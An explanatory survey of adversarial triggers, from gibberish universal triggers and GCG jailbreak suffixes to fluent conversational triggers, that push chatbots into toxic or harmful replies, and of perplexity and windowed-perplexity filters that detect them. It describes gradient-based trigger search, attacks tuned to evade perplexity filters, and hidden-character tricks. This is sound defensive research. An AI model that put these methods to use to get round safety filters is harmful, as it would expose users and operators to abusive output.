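# Fluent adversarial triggers that make chatbots reply toxically, and what language-model loss can detect

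## Chatbots, toxic replies and language-model loss

An adversarial trigger is text, found by automatic search, that an attacker adds to a language model's input to make a chosen bad output more likely. For chatbots, that output is usually abusive or hateful speech. The first such triggers, from 2019, were strings of unrelated words and word fragments, which a program that measures how probable a text is can easily detect. Later methods produce triggers that look like ordinary turns in a conversation. Much of the research since then is about how much probability checks still help against these triggers, and what other defences work.

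In an invented but typical example, a conversation opens with a sentence about dog breeds, and the chatbot answers that it grew up with a terrier. The attacker writes the third turn, a grammatical message that stays on dogs but complains about the sort of people who buy them. The chatbot then insults a whole group of people. This layout follows *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, in which Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) generated 100 conversations of ten turns each, always with the attack on the third turn. Half started from neutral encyclopedia topics and half from more sensitive topics on the discussion site Reddit. The party that writes the trigger is the adversary, and the dialogue model that replies to it is the defender. In these experiments, DialoGPT generated both sides of the conversation.

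### How a dialogue model produces a reply

Several of the studies on toxic replies use DialoGPT. Zhang, Sun and colleagues built it at Microsoft (*DialoGPT*, 2019) on the architecture of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model that continues any text it receives. DialoGPT processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. To reply, it joins all the turns so far into one long text and computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. A separate procedure picks one token and appends it to the text. These two steps repeat until the procedure picks a token that marks the end of the turn.

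If the history is the token sequence $S = x_1, \dots, x_m$ and the reply is $T = x_{m+1}, \dots, x_N$, the probability of the whole reply is the product of these steps:

$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Every factor in the product depends on the full history, including the adversary's latest message, so changing that message changes the probability of every possible reply. A trigger is a message that makes toxic replies more likely. The effect can also compound, because a hostile word in the reply becomes part of the context from which the model computes the next word.

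Whether a chatbot replies toxically also depends on how it picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several partial replies at once and returns the most probable reply it finds. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after discarding the unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding and beam search always give the same reply to the same history, but a chatbot that samples may answer a message harmlessly nine times and abusively the tenth. A reported attack rate therefore applies to a model with particular decoding settings. Zhang and colleagues released DialoGPT's parameters but withheld their own generation code, citing the model's occasional toxic outputs.

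### Why provocation draws hostility

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the replies people actually wrote become more probable given the messages they were answering. DialoGPT was trained on about 147 million exchanges from Reddit comment chains between 2005 and 2017. The training objective doesn't distinguish polite replies from rude ones. If people on Reddit tend to answer sneers with sneers, a model that predicts Reddit well will assign a high probability to sneering replies in those exchanges.

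Zhang and colleagues tried to clean the data by excluding many subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) where offensive content was likely and dropping any exchange in which the reply matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases. But a blocklist misses contemptuous replies that contain none of its phrases. The researchers warn that the model may still produce offensive text and may express agreement with offensive statements.

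Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, measured that second tendency. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half chosen at random and half because a classifier had marked the last comment as offensive, and had DialoGPT and the much larger GPT-3 add a reply to each. Five crowd workers then labelled every thread for offensiveness and for whether each comment agreed with the earlier ones. Human replies agreed with offensive comments 42% of the time and with safe comments only 13% of the time. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly scroll past it, while those who like it reply, which would leave disagreement underrepresented in the replies used to train models.

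The blocklist seems to have reduced DialoGPT's profanity more than its offensiveness. Crowd workers labeled 179 of its 2,000 replies as offensive, and only about 3% of those contained profanity, compared with 66% of the offensive comments that Reddit users wrote.

Agreeing with an offensive comment differs from turning abusive. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) measured toxic replies more directly. They gave two public chatbots posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its toxicity, and scored both the posts and the replies. The shares they report imply that TwitterBot, a model fine-tuned on Twitter data, gave toxic replies to about 15% of the toxic posts and under 4% of the others. For the small version of BlenderBot, which had further training on polite conversation, the figures are about 11% and 7%. Toxic posts were more likely to draw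 toxic replies from both models, by a lot for TwitterBot and modestly for BlenderBot, but most toxic posts still got a non-toxic reply.

### What "toxic" means in these experiments

All of these figures depend on a person or a program judging whether text is toxic. Human judgement is the standard, but people disagree about what is toxic. In the data of Baheti and colleagues, two crowd workers gave the same offensiveness label 82.8% of the time, though much of that agreement comes from the many comments that nobody would object to. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect), was only 0.42, and it fell to 0.32 on the chatbots' replies.

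Human labelling is slow, so experiments mostly use a toxicity classifier, a model trained on human labels to estimate how people would judge new text. The classifier gives each text a score, and the experimenter picks the threshold above which text counts as toxic. "Toxic" in a results table normally means that the score passed this threshold. The score is an estimate of human judgement, and people agree only moderately on what is toxic.

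Mehrabi and colleagues used three classifiers. Toxic-bert is an open model that the company Unitary trained on data from a public competition run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective API is a Jigsaw web service that gives short texts scores between 0 and 1. The third classifier comes from ParlAI, Facebook's platform for dialogue research, and goes back to *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), which applied a safety classifier to both users' messages and the bot's intended replies. That work followed from *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), in which people wrote offensive messages meant to get past a classifier, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the ones that succeeded. Those messages contained less profanity than earlier datasets and relied more on figurative language, negation and knowledge of the world.

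Mehrabi and colleagues found that, of the three classifiers, Toxic-bert was the least sensitive and the ParlAI safety classifier the most, with Perspective in between and closest to human judgement. They counted a text as toxic under Perspective at a score of 0.5 and kept the developers' default thresholds for the other two. The attack success rate, the share of attacked conversations in which the defender's reply is judged toxic, therefore differs between classifiers even on the same replies. The rate is also subject to sampling error. With 100 conversations, a measured rate of 20% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between two attacks are hard to interpret.

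The threshold of 0.5 has some support. Si and colleagues also used it, and three of them labelled 950 queries and replies by hand to check it. They report 92.9% agreement with Perspective, although the correlation was a more moderate 0.54. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective was never fit for its central role in research. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it meets either half of that definition. The score reflects the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, assuming that half of all text is toxic, which isn't true of any real forum. It does not measure how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it.

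Two of their criticisms matter particularly for chatbots. Perspective scores each text in isolation, so if a chatbot answers a slur with cheerful agreement, the reply can score as harmless. Baheti and colleagues documented this kind of contextual offence, so a success rate based on Perspective probably misses some bad replies. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, in which a later version of the service labelled 49% fewer prompts as toxic. Perspective figures from 2022 and 2025 may therefore not be on the same scale.

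As of October 2026, Perspective is still running. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, its last day is 31 December 2026, requests for access closed in February, and there is no direct help with migration. Some researchers still use it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) measures model outputs with Perspective, citing its credibility in academic research and its range of categories. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity in gaming communities, lists Perspective alongside OpenAI's moderation service, a Chinese-language classifier, and general-purpose language models used as detectors, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

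Each replacement for Perspective has drawbacks. Detoxify, the open package that includes Toxic-bert, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. For the same reason, agreement between Toxic-bert and Perspective in an older experiment is weaker confirmation than it looks. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Guard models with downloadable weights, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written policy as part of their input, so whoever writes the policy defines toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues advise using human labels where possible, or else open-weight classifiers with a fixed version and calibrated scores. They have also archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets. From January 2027, nobody will be able to score new replies with Perspective, which produced many of the original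 numbers in the early trigger experiments.

### Triggers and what the adversary can see

A trigger may be a whole message or part of one. A universal adversarial trigger (UAT) works whatever input it accompanies, so the adversary can find it once and reuse it. Other triggers are specific to one conversation, so the adversary has to produce a new one each time.

How an adversary finds a trigger depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the adversary has the model's parameters and can calculate how much any change to the trigger raises the probability of a toxic reply. The search for a UAT needs white-box access because it maximises the log-probability of a set of toxic outputs. With black-box access, the adversary can only send messages and read the replies, as a user does.

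Restricting attackers to black-box access gives a chatbot only limited protection, because triggers can transfer between models. Si and colleagues prepared their attack on two chatbots and then tried it on three others, including DialoGPT. It drew some toxic replies from all three. An attacker could search for triggers on an open model and then use them against a closed commercial system.

### Loss and perplexity

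The probabilities that a model uses to write text can also score text that somebody else wrote. Language-model loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a text. For a message $u$ with tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$:

$$L(u) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(u_n \mid u_1, \dots, u_{n-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $\mathrm{PPL}(u) = e^{L(u)}$. Both rise as the text becomes less expected.

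Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a message the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05. Their negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 2.30, 1.39 and 3.00, which add up to 8.29 before rounding. The mean loss is therefore about 2.07 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and the perplexity is $e^{2.07}$, or about 7.95. The model predicted this message about as well as if each token had been one of eight equally likely options.

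Now suppose the last token is ten thousand times less probable, at 0.000005. The message's perplexity rises tenfold, to about 80. In a message of forty tokens, the same drop would raise the perplexity by only about 26%, because the average spreads it over all forty. A short burst of nonsense in a long, normal message may therefore raise its perplexity too little to be noticed. One remedy is windowed perplexity, the highest perplexity in any short stretch of the text.

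Mehrabi and colleagues scored text with GPT-2 and found an average perplexity of about 39 for ordinary DialoGPT conversation, which corresponds to a loss of 3.7 nats. The gibberish triggers had a perplexity of around ten million, or a loss of 16 nats, while fluent triggers were far closer to ordinary conversation. These values depend on the scoring model, and one trained on other data would give different values. The scoring model doesn't have to be the chatbot under attack, so a defender can use any language model whose probabilities are available as a filter in front of the chatbot.

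### A message alone and a message in context

The formula above scores a message as if nothing came before it. One can also score it given the conversation history $h$, by putting the history in front when computing each probability:

$$L(u \mid h) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(u_n \mid h, u_1, \dots, u_{n-1})$$

This is the conditional loss, and DialoGPT's training minimises essentially this quantity. *Language Model as an Annotator* (2021), which uses DialoGPT to mark up dialogues for summarisation, writes it as a sum over the tokens of a response given the previous turn. The average is better for comparing messages of different lengths, because a sum grows with every extra token.

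The two losses can differ sharply. "Twice, in March" is an odd way to open a conversation but a natural answer to a question about how often someone has been to Oslo, so its loss is high on its own and low in context. A well-formed sentence about mortgage rates has a low loss on its own and a higher one in the middle of a chat about terriers. A filter that looks only at the message can detect broken language, but it needs the conversation history to detect a change of subject.

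Both versions measure how predictable a text is, not how harmful it is. Once an exchange has turned nasty, a model of internet conversation may assign a high probability to an insult. Adding the history could then lower the loss of a hostile message, making it harder to detect.

### Scoring a detector

A likelihood filter flags a message when its loss or perplexity exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. The share of harmless messages that a detector flags is its false-positive rate. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* points out that when safety classifiers flag too many safe messages, they spoil the conversation. This problem is worse when attacks are rare. If one message in a thousand is an attack, a detector that catches every attack with a false-positive rate of 1% still flags about ten harmless messages for each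 real attack.

Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless message, with ties counting as half. Suppose two attacks have losses of 5.0 and 3.2, and two harmless messages have losses of 2.0 and 3.6. The attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no chatbot operator would tolerate, a detector can score 0.95 and still miss most attacks at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

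## Gibberish triggers and why language-model loss flags them

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced universal adversarial triggers (UATs) and tested them on classifiers, question-answering systems and text generators. Using a UAT doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so whoever finds one can share it with anyone. Putting three unrelated words in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%, and ten words cut it to 13%.

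### How the search works

Let $a$ be the trigger, $t$ an input, $f(a; t)$ the model's output on the two joined together, and $\tilde{y}$ the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the trigger that minimises an attack loss $\mathcal{L}$, averaged over a collection of inputs $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(a; t)) \right]$$

The attack loss measures how far the model is from giving the wanted output, and it differs from the language-model loss of a message. Averaging the attack loss over inputs makes the trigger universal, because a trigger that works with only one input has a high average loss.

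A text generator can't give the same output after every input, so for GPT-2 Wallace and colleagues used a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of racist statements as targets and aimed for text with similar content. They write the loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{Y},\, t \sim \mathcal{T}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log\left(1 - p(y_i \mid a, t, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

which falls as the model assigns more probability to each token of the targets. The targets were at first racist tweets and the inputs non-racist ones. Later the researchers found that thirty racist statements of their own, with no inputs at all, gave similar results.

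Trying every trigger is impossible. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens allow about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ different six-token sequences. The search instead uses the model's gradients to guess which replacements are worth trying. A model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the attack loss changes as those numbers change. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token now at position $i$ and $e'$ that of a possible replacement, then to a first approximation

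$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e_i) + (e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}$$

The first term is the same for every replacement, so the search ranks the whole vocabulary by the second term. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current token were at $(1, 0)$ and the gradient were $(0.5, -2)$. Moving to a token at $(0, 1)$ would change the loss by about $-0.5 - 2 = -2.5$, while moving to one at $(2, 0)$ would raise it by about 0.5. One gradient calculation gives an estimate of this change for each of the 50,257 tokens.

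The approximation is reliable only for small changes to an embedding, and another token's embedding may be far away. The search therefore puts the most promising candidates into the trigger one at a time, computes the actual loss for each, and keeps the best. For GPT-2, it began with six copies of "a" and tested 100 candidates per position, working left to right and repeating until the trigger stopped changing.

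This objective doesn't reward readable text, because it includes the probability of the targets given the trigger but not the probability of the trigger itself, $p(a)$. A replacement that lowers the attack loss even slightly is therefore an improvement, even if it turns a phrase into nonsense. Readable sequences are also a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so the search is unlikely to find one by chance. Single-word triggers are an exception, since they contain no phrase to turn into nonsense. For example, in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding the ordinary word "nobody" made a model label 99.43% of the valid inferences as contradictions.

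### What the trigger did to GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues ran the search on the smallest public version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The search produced a six-token trigger made of run-together word fragments, some in capitals, followed by the name of a racial group. They gave the model this trigger as its only input, sampled 100 continuations and labelled them by hand. They classed 98% as racial or offensive and 63% as explicitly racist.

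The 63% is more informative than the 98%, because "racial or offensive" includes text that merely concerns race, which is a likely subject after a trigger that names a racial group. The published breakdown behind the 98% also contains an error, since its four categories add up to 110 for 100 samples. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, on a question they describe as highly subjective.

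In a control experiment where the group's name was the only input, 2 of 100 samples were explicitly racist, so the meaningless fragments accounted for most of the effect. The researchers could also substitute other groups' names and still get abusive text.

The same trigger worked on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, where 58% of the samples were explicitly racist. With 100 samples per model, the gap between 63% and 58% is well within sampling error. The larger model's output was more fluent.

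### Which parts of the trigger matter

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) tested variations of this trigger in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* Only six of the 24 possible orders of its four words produced coherent racist text, and five of those six had the meaningful word at the end. Shuffling also changes how the model splits the words into tokens, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of order. The number of racist outputs fell with each word the researchers deleted from the left. When they tried each of 100 random English words in the last position, only five gave problematic output.

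Subhash and colleagues suggest that a trigger acts as a compressed stand-in for the text it was optimised to produce. They averaged GPT-2's final-layer representations of each trigger and of several groups of sentences, then measured the distances between these averages. The trigger for racist text lay close to racist sentences, including ones not used in the search, and further from positive sentences about the same racial groups. But the triggers for anti-vaccination and flat-Earth text lay close to sentences on both sides of those debates, and the text GPT-2 generated from them sometimes supported the opposite side. In those two cases, the triggers seem to have controlled the topic better than the opinion. The comparison doesn't establish that similarity inside the model causes the output.

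Blocking this string would achieve little. Wallace and colleagues restarted their search several times and reached a similar loss each time, which implies that many effective triggers exist. A useful defence has to rely on something that gibberish triggers have in common.

### Transfer to later models

Gibberish triggers sometimes transfer to other models. Subhash and colleagues found that the GPT-2 trigger also made OPT-350M, a different model of similar size, produce racist text. In 2023, Zou and colleagues adapted the search to chatbots that refuse harmful requests. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), finds a string to append to a request so that the model starts its answer by agreeing. Their results led many people to believe that such strings work across models in general.

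Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models. They used GCG to optimise 20-token triggers on 25 harmful instructions and measured how many percentage points each trigger added to a model's rate of harmful answers. Triggers found on the Vicuna and Guanaco models transferred to only some models. On average, they added nothing for versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling. Those versions had all gone through preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or other models rank higher. Even triggers optimised directly on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model added only 4 points on average, and triggers didn't transfer reliably between that model and the 7-billion-parameter version.

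Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much more vulnerable to triggers. Without a trigger, one of them, Saferpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to about 2% of the unsafe instructions in five test sets, close to the rate for the preference-trained models. But GCG found effective triggers for it within the first few steps. For several models of this kind, the triggers also worked on requests not used in the search, including requests for hate speech. A chatbot's good behaviour on ordinary tests is therefore poor evidence that it will resist a trigger.

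Meade and colleagues used a single attack method and limited each search to 24 hours, and they don't rule out transferable triggers. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo reported by Zou and colleagues, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Their experiments also concern requests for harmful content, whereas a trigger in a conversation has to provoke abuse that nobody asked for. Preference training probably helps against such triggers too, though they didn't measure this.

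### Why gibberish has a high loss

A simple bound shows how far gibberish is from normal text. Suppose somebody picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of size $V$. Whatever language model does the scoring, the expected loss per token is

$$-\frac{1}{V} \sum_{v=1}^{V} \log p(v \mid \text{context}) \;\geq\; \log V$$

with equality only if the model considers every token equally likely. For GPT-2, $\log V$ is about 10.8 nats, against 3.7 for ordinary DialoGPT conversation.

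A trigger search picks tokens without regard to how probable they are, and the resulting triggers have a loss as high as that of random tokens or higher, at about 16 nats for Mehrabi and colleagues' UATs. When such a trigger is the whole message, its loss is so far above that of normal conversation that the exact threshold hardly matters. Any threshold between 6 and 10 nats, or a perplexity between about 400 and 22,000, separates their average losses.

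However, meaningless text isn't always improbable. GCG starts from a row of twenty exclamation marks, and *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) reports that harmful requests followed by that row had a GPT-2 perplexity below 18. After the first few exclamation marks, the model can easily predict the next one. These strings didn't work as attacks, so their low perplexity did no harm.

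### The first perplexity filters

Soon after GCG's release, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity filters against it in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They measured each prompt's perplexity with the model they were protecting, and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests in ordinary English. Every AdvBench request therefore passes the filter on its own, and the filter flags a GCG prompt because of the strange string at the end rather than the harmful request before it.

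The filter stopped every GCG attack on four of the five models and all but 1% on the fifth. But it also flagged harmless messages. When Jain and colleagues ran it on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set, it flagged 6.3% of them on average, ranging from 2.7% with Falcon to 11.1% with Vicuna. If one message in a thousand were an attack, that average would mean about 63 false alarms for each real one. The researchers say that dropping around one harmless query in ten is untenable, and suggest using the filter to pick out messages for further checks rather than to reject them.

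Alon and Kamfonas looked more closely at where the false alarms come from, using GPT-2 to score 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all except the rows of exclamation marks were above 200. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. The high-scoring ordinary prompts were mostly single words and short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

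Short messages are a problem for perplexity filters because one unusual token can dominate the average loss. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that "This film is good" has a GPT-2 perplexity of about 137 and that doubling the final "d" raises it to 1,045, enough to set off a filter with a threshold of 1,000. Chat is full of short messages. One-word turns such as "thanks" and "ok" had no defined perplexity in Alon and Kamfonas's data, since a lone token has no earlier text to predict it from. Scoring each message together with the conversation history would avoid that failure.

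The best single perplexity threshold in their study was about 1,000. They judged detectors by the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged messages that are attacks, and gives more weight to the former. A threshold of 400 scored 83.3%, a threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2%, and a small classifier that used both perplexity and message length scored 94.2%. Length helps because a GCG prompt contains a full request plus a long suffix, while harmless prompts with extreme perplexity tend to be short.

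That classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set according to the paper's results table, but all of them according to the text. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexities similar to those of normal text.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) later confirmed both the strength and the weakness. In its tests of attacks hidden in material that Google's Gemini models process, a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against a search that produces unreadable strings, but badly against readable attacks. The report also warns of false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics. The filter can run with almost no extra computation, because a model already computes the necessary probabilities while processing the prompt.

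### Short odd spans in long messages

An attacker can also hide gibberish by surrounding it with normal text. Take a message of 100 tokens in which 95 have a loss of 3.5 nats and five have a loss of 12. The average is

$$\frac{95 \times 3.5 + 5 \times 12}{100} = 3.925$$

or about 3.93 nats, which is a perplexity of about 51. Without the odd span it would be about 33. Plenty of harmless messages differ by more than that, so no sensible threshold on the whole message would catch the five strange tokens.

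The same dilution affects real attacks. The blog post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* repeats Alon and Kamfonas's measurements and shows that a simple average of two parts reproduces their finding that perplexity falls as attack prompts get longer. In this model, a request of about 14 tokens with a perplexity of 10 and a 28-token suffix with a perplexity of 25,000 have a combined perplexity of roughly 1,700. With a 970-token request, the combined perplexity would be only about 12.5. In the post's data, prompts with and without an adversarial suffix become hard to tell apart as they approach 1,000 tokens. A length-based classifier trained on short attacks would not help with these long prompts.

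Windowed perplexity exposes the odd span. In the 100-token message, a five-token window that covers the span has an average loss of 12 nats, or a perplexity of about 163,000, while a window over normal text has a perplexity of 33. A ten-token window over the same span includes five normal tokens, which lowers the average loss to 7.75 nats and the perplexity to about 2,300. That still stands out here, but a weaker anomaly might not. Moving the window one token at a time also helps, because fixed blocks of five may split the odd span, leaving at most three or four of its tokens in any one block.

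Scoring short windows increases the risk of false alarms. A 100-token message contains 96 overlapping five-token windows, and a rare name or a typing error in any of them can set off the filter. If each window had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold and the windows were independent, the filter would flag about 9% of harmless messages. Overlapping windows share tokens, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 0.1%. Jain and colleagues tested ten-token windows, with the threshold again set to the AdvBench maximum. On average, the windowed filter flagged 8.9% of harmless instructions, compared with 6.3% when it scored whole prompts. The windowed rate was 16% with Guanaco as the scoring model, but with ChatGLM and MPT-Chat it was slightly lower than the whole-prompt rate.

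To control this, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) fixes the false-positive rate first, using an eight-token rolling window and a threshold that 99.9% of natural text passes. It replaces the neural language model with a bigram model, which estimates each token's probability from how often it follows the previous one in a large body of text. The scores don't depend on which chatbot the filter protects, and anyone can trace a high score to a rare pair of tokens.

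A windowed filter can still flag the wrong part of an attack message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, checked where alarms occurred in 1,012 attacks from GCG and four other methods. Only 17–46% of the windowed-perplexity alarms fell inside the adversarial suffix. Their own detector looks for a lasting change in the model's uncertainty about the next token, and 79.6% of its alarms fell inside the suffix.

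All these filters assume that the attacker ignores them. Jain and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the filter and adds perplexity to the attack loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much weight the search gives to probable text. At $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly all the triggers passed the whole-message filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher weights, the triggers stopped working as attacks. Shortening the trigger from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. GCG, which changes one token at a time, was poor at finding strings that were both probable and effective. The windowed filter therefore succeeded against this attacker partly because the search methods available in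 2023 were limited, and Jain and colleagues left open whether better ones would overcome it.

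## What makes a trigger imperceptible

Text must have high probability under a language model to get past a perplexity filter. That may not be enough in a conversation, where an ordinary sentence can still be out of place. Mehrabi and colleagues call a trigger imperceptible if it fits the conversation in fluency, relevance and coherence. The message is still visible to everyone, and it need not be polite.

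### Fluency, relevance and coherence

Mehrabi and colleagues had crowd workers rate the attack message for fluency and relevance, and the whole conversation for coherence, each on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). To see how the three differ, suppose a user has asked how often to brush a terrier, and the chatbot has answered that twice a week is enough.

A message is fluent if it reads like something a competent speaker would write, even if it doesn't fit the conversation. In an exchange about terriers, "The museum closes at five on Sundays" is fluent but unrelated to anything said before it.

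A message is relevant if it concerns the same subject as the previous turns. In a conversation about grooming a terrier, "Terrier coat comb week brush twice" is relevant because every word relates to that subject. But it isn't a sentence, and nobody could tell whether it is a question, an answer or an objection.

A message is coherent if the conversation as a whole still makes sense with the message in it. In a conversation about brushing, "Sorry must go, doorbell is ring, we talk after" is coherent despite its broken English and change of subject, because the user is clearly leaving the chat and giving a reason.

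A message such as "Mine hates the brush, so once a week would suit us both" has all three properties. A message's loss on its own roughly measures its fluency, while its loss given the conversation history also partly reflects its relevance and coherence. Neither loss replaces human judgement, although the raters agreed only moderately on these properties. Fleiss' kappa, another agreement measure that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.44 to 0.59.

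Other researchers use "imperceptible" in a similar way outside dialogue. *The Silent Saboteur* (2025) attacks systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Three annotators judged whether its successful attacks showed natural reasoning without obviously malicious content. They said yes in 90% of judgements on factual questions and 97% on questions of opinion, though these covered only 17 and 49 cases respectively.

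### Who is meant not to notice

Whether an attack has to look natural depends on who is watching. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of banned visitors trying to get past a face-recognition camera. Their disguise has to look like a real face if security guards are also present, but otherwise they can wear anything that fools the camera.

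In a private chat, the attacker is usually the only person present, so there may be no human to fool. Fooling a human matters if moderators review the logs or the chatbot takes part in a group conversation. Naturalness also matters because, as Mehrabi and colleagues point out, ordinary users can set off the same toxic replies by accident, and they are much more likely to type a fluent sentence than a string of word fragments.

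Statistical filters don't always flag the same text that a person would notice. A doubled letter can set off a perplexity filter even though a reader hardly notices it, and a filter that ignores the conversation history can't detect the museum sentence.

With a voice assistant, the speech recogniser also has to transcribe the trigger correctly. It turns sound into text for the dialogue model, and it generally favours word sequences that people are likely to say. The run-together word fragments in the 2019 GPT-2 trigger have no agreed pronunciation. If an attacker tried to say them, the recogniser would probably write down similar-sounding ordinary words. That would probably stop the trigger from working, since even reordering its words usually did.

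Mehrabi and colleagues therefore argue that fluent triggers can succeed against voice assistants but gibberish can't. They didn't test this on speech. The argument is stronger for gibberish made of word fragments than for lists of real but unrelated words, which an attacker can read aloud and the speech recogniser may transcribe correctly.

The argument also doesn't require the audio to sound natural. Gilmer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which devices recognised commands in noises that people couldn't understand. Speech recognition restricts only the text that reaches the dialogue model. A person in the room might still notice a strange noise, and how suspicious it seems would depend on the setting.

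### Other meanings of "imperceptible"

In research on images, an imperceptible change is one that people can't see. The attacker starts with an image $x$ that a model classifies correctly and looks for a version $x'$ that it gets wrong, under the condition

$$\rho(x, x') \leq \epsilon$$

where $\rho$ measures the distance between the two images and $\epsilon$ is a small limit. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, use this general form and note that distances between pixel values commonly stand in for human perception. They are a poor substitute. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely visible but usually produces a large distance.

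The adversary writes a dialogue trigger as a new message, so there is no original $x$ for a reader to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of attack a "non-suspicious input", meaning any input that would look real to a person. They found no compelling real-world case in which an attacker needed a change that nobody could distinguish from the original.

Text can also contain changes that readers cannot see. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, insert invisible characters, swap letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, or use control codes that reorder or delete characters. One such change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three broke most of them. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) had already found that look-alike characters badly hurt language-processing systems but affected human readers only mildly or not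 at all. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible and look-alike characters survived delivery by text message and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

These attacks are almost the opposite of fluent triggers, because people see nothing wrong but the model receives unusual tokens, which a likelihood filter would probably flag. Boucher and colleagues recommend cleaning the input before the model processes it. This can remove hidden characters, but a fluent trigger contains none.

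Attacks that reword an existing text aim to preserve its meaning. Counting changed words is a poor check on this because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, as Guo and colleagues note. They instead use a language model to measure similarity of meaning, and add a second term that rewards fluency.

Automatic measures like these can overstate how natural the result looks. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people short reviews, some untouched and some altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked reviews and 21.4% of the untouched ones. A trigger that a fifth of readers suspect may therefore be no more conspicuous than normal text.

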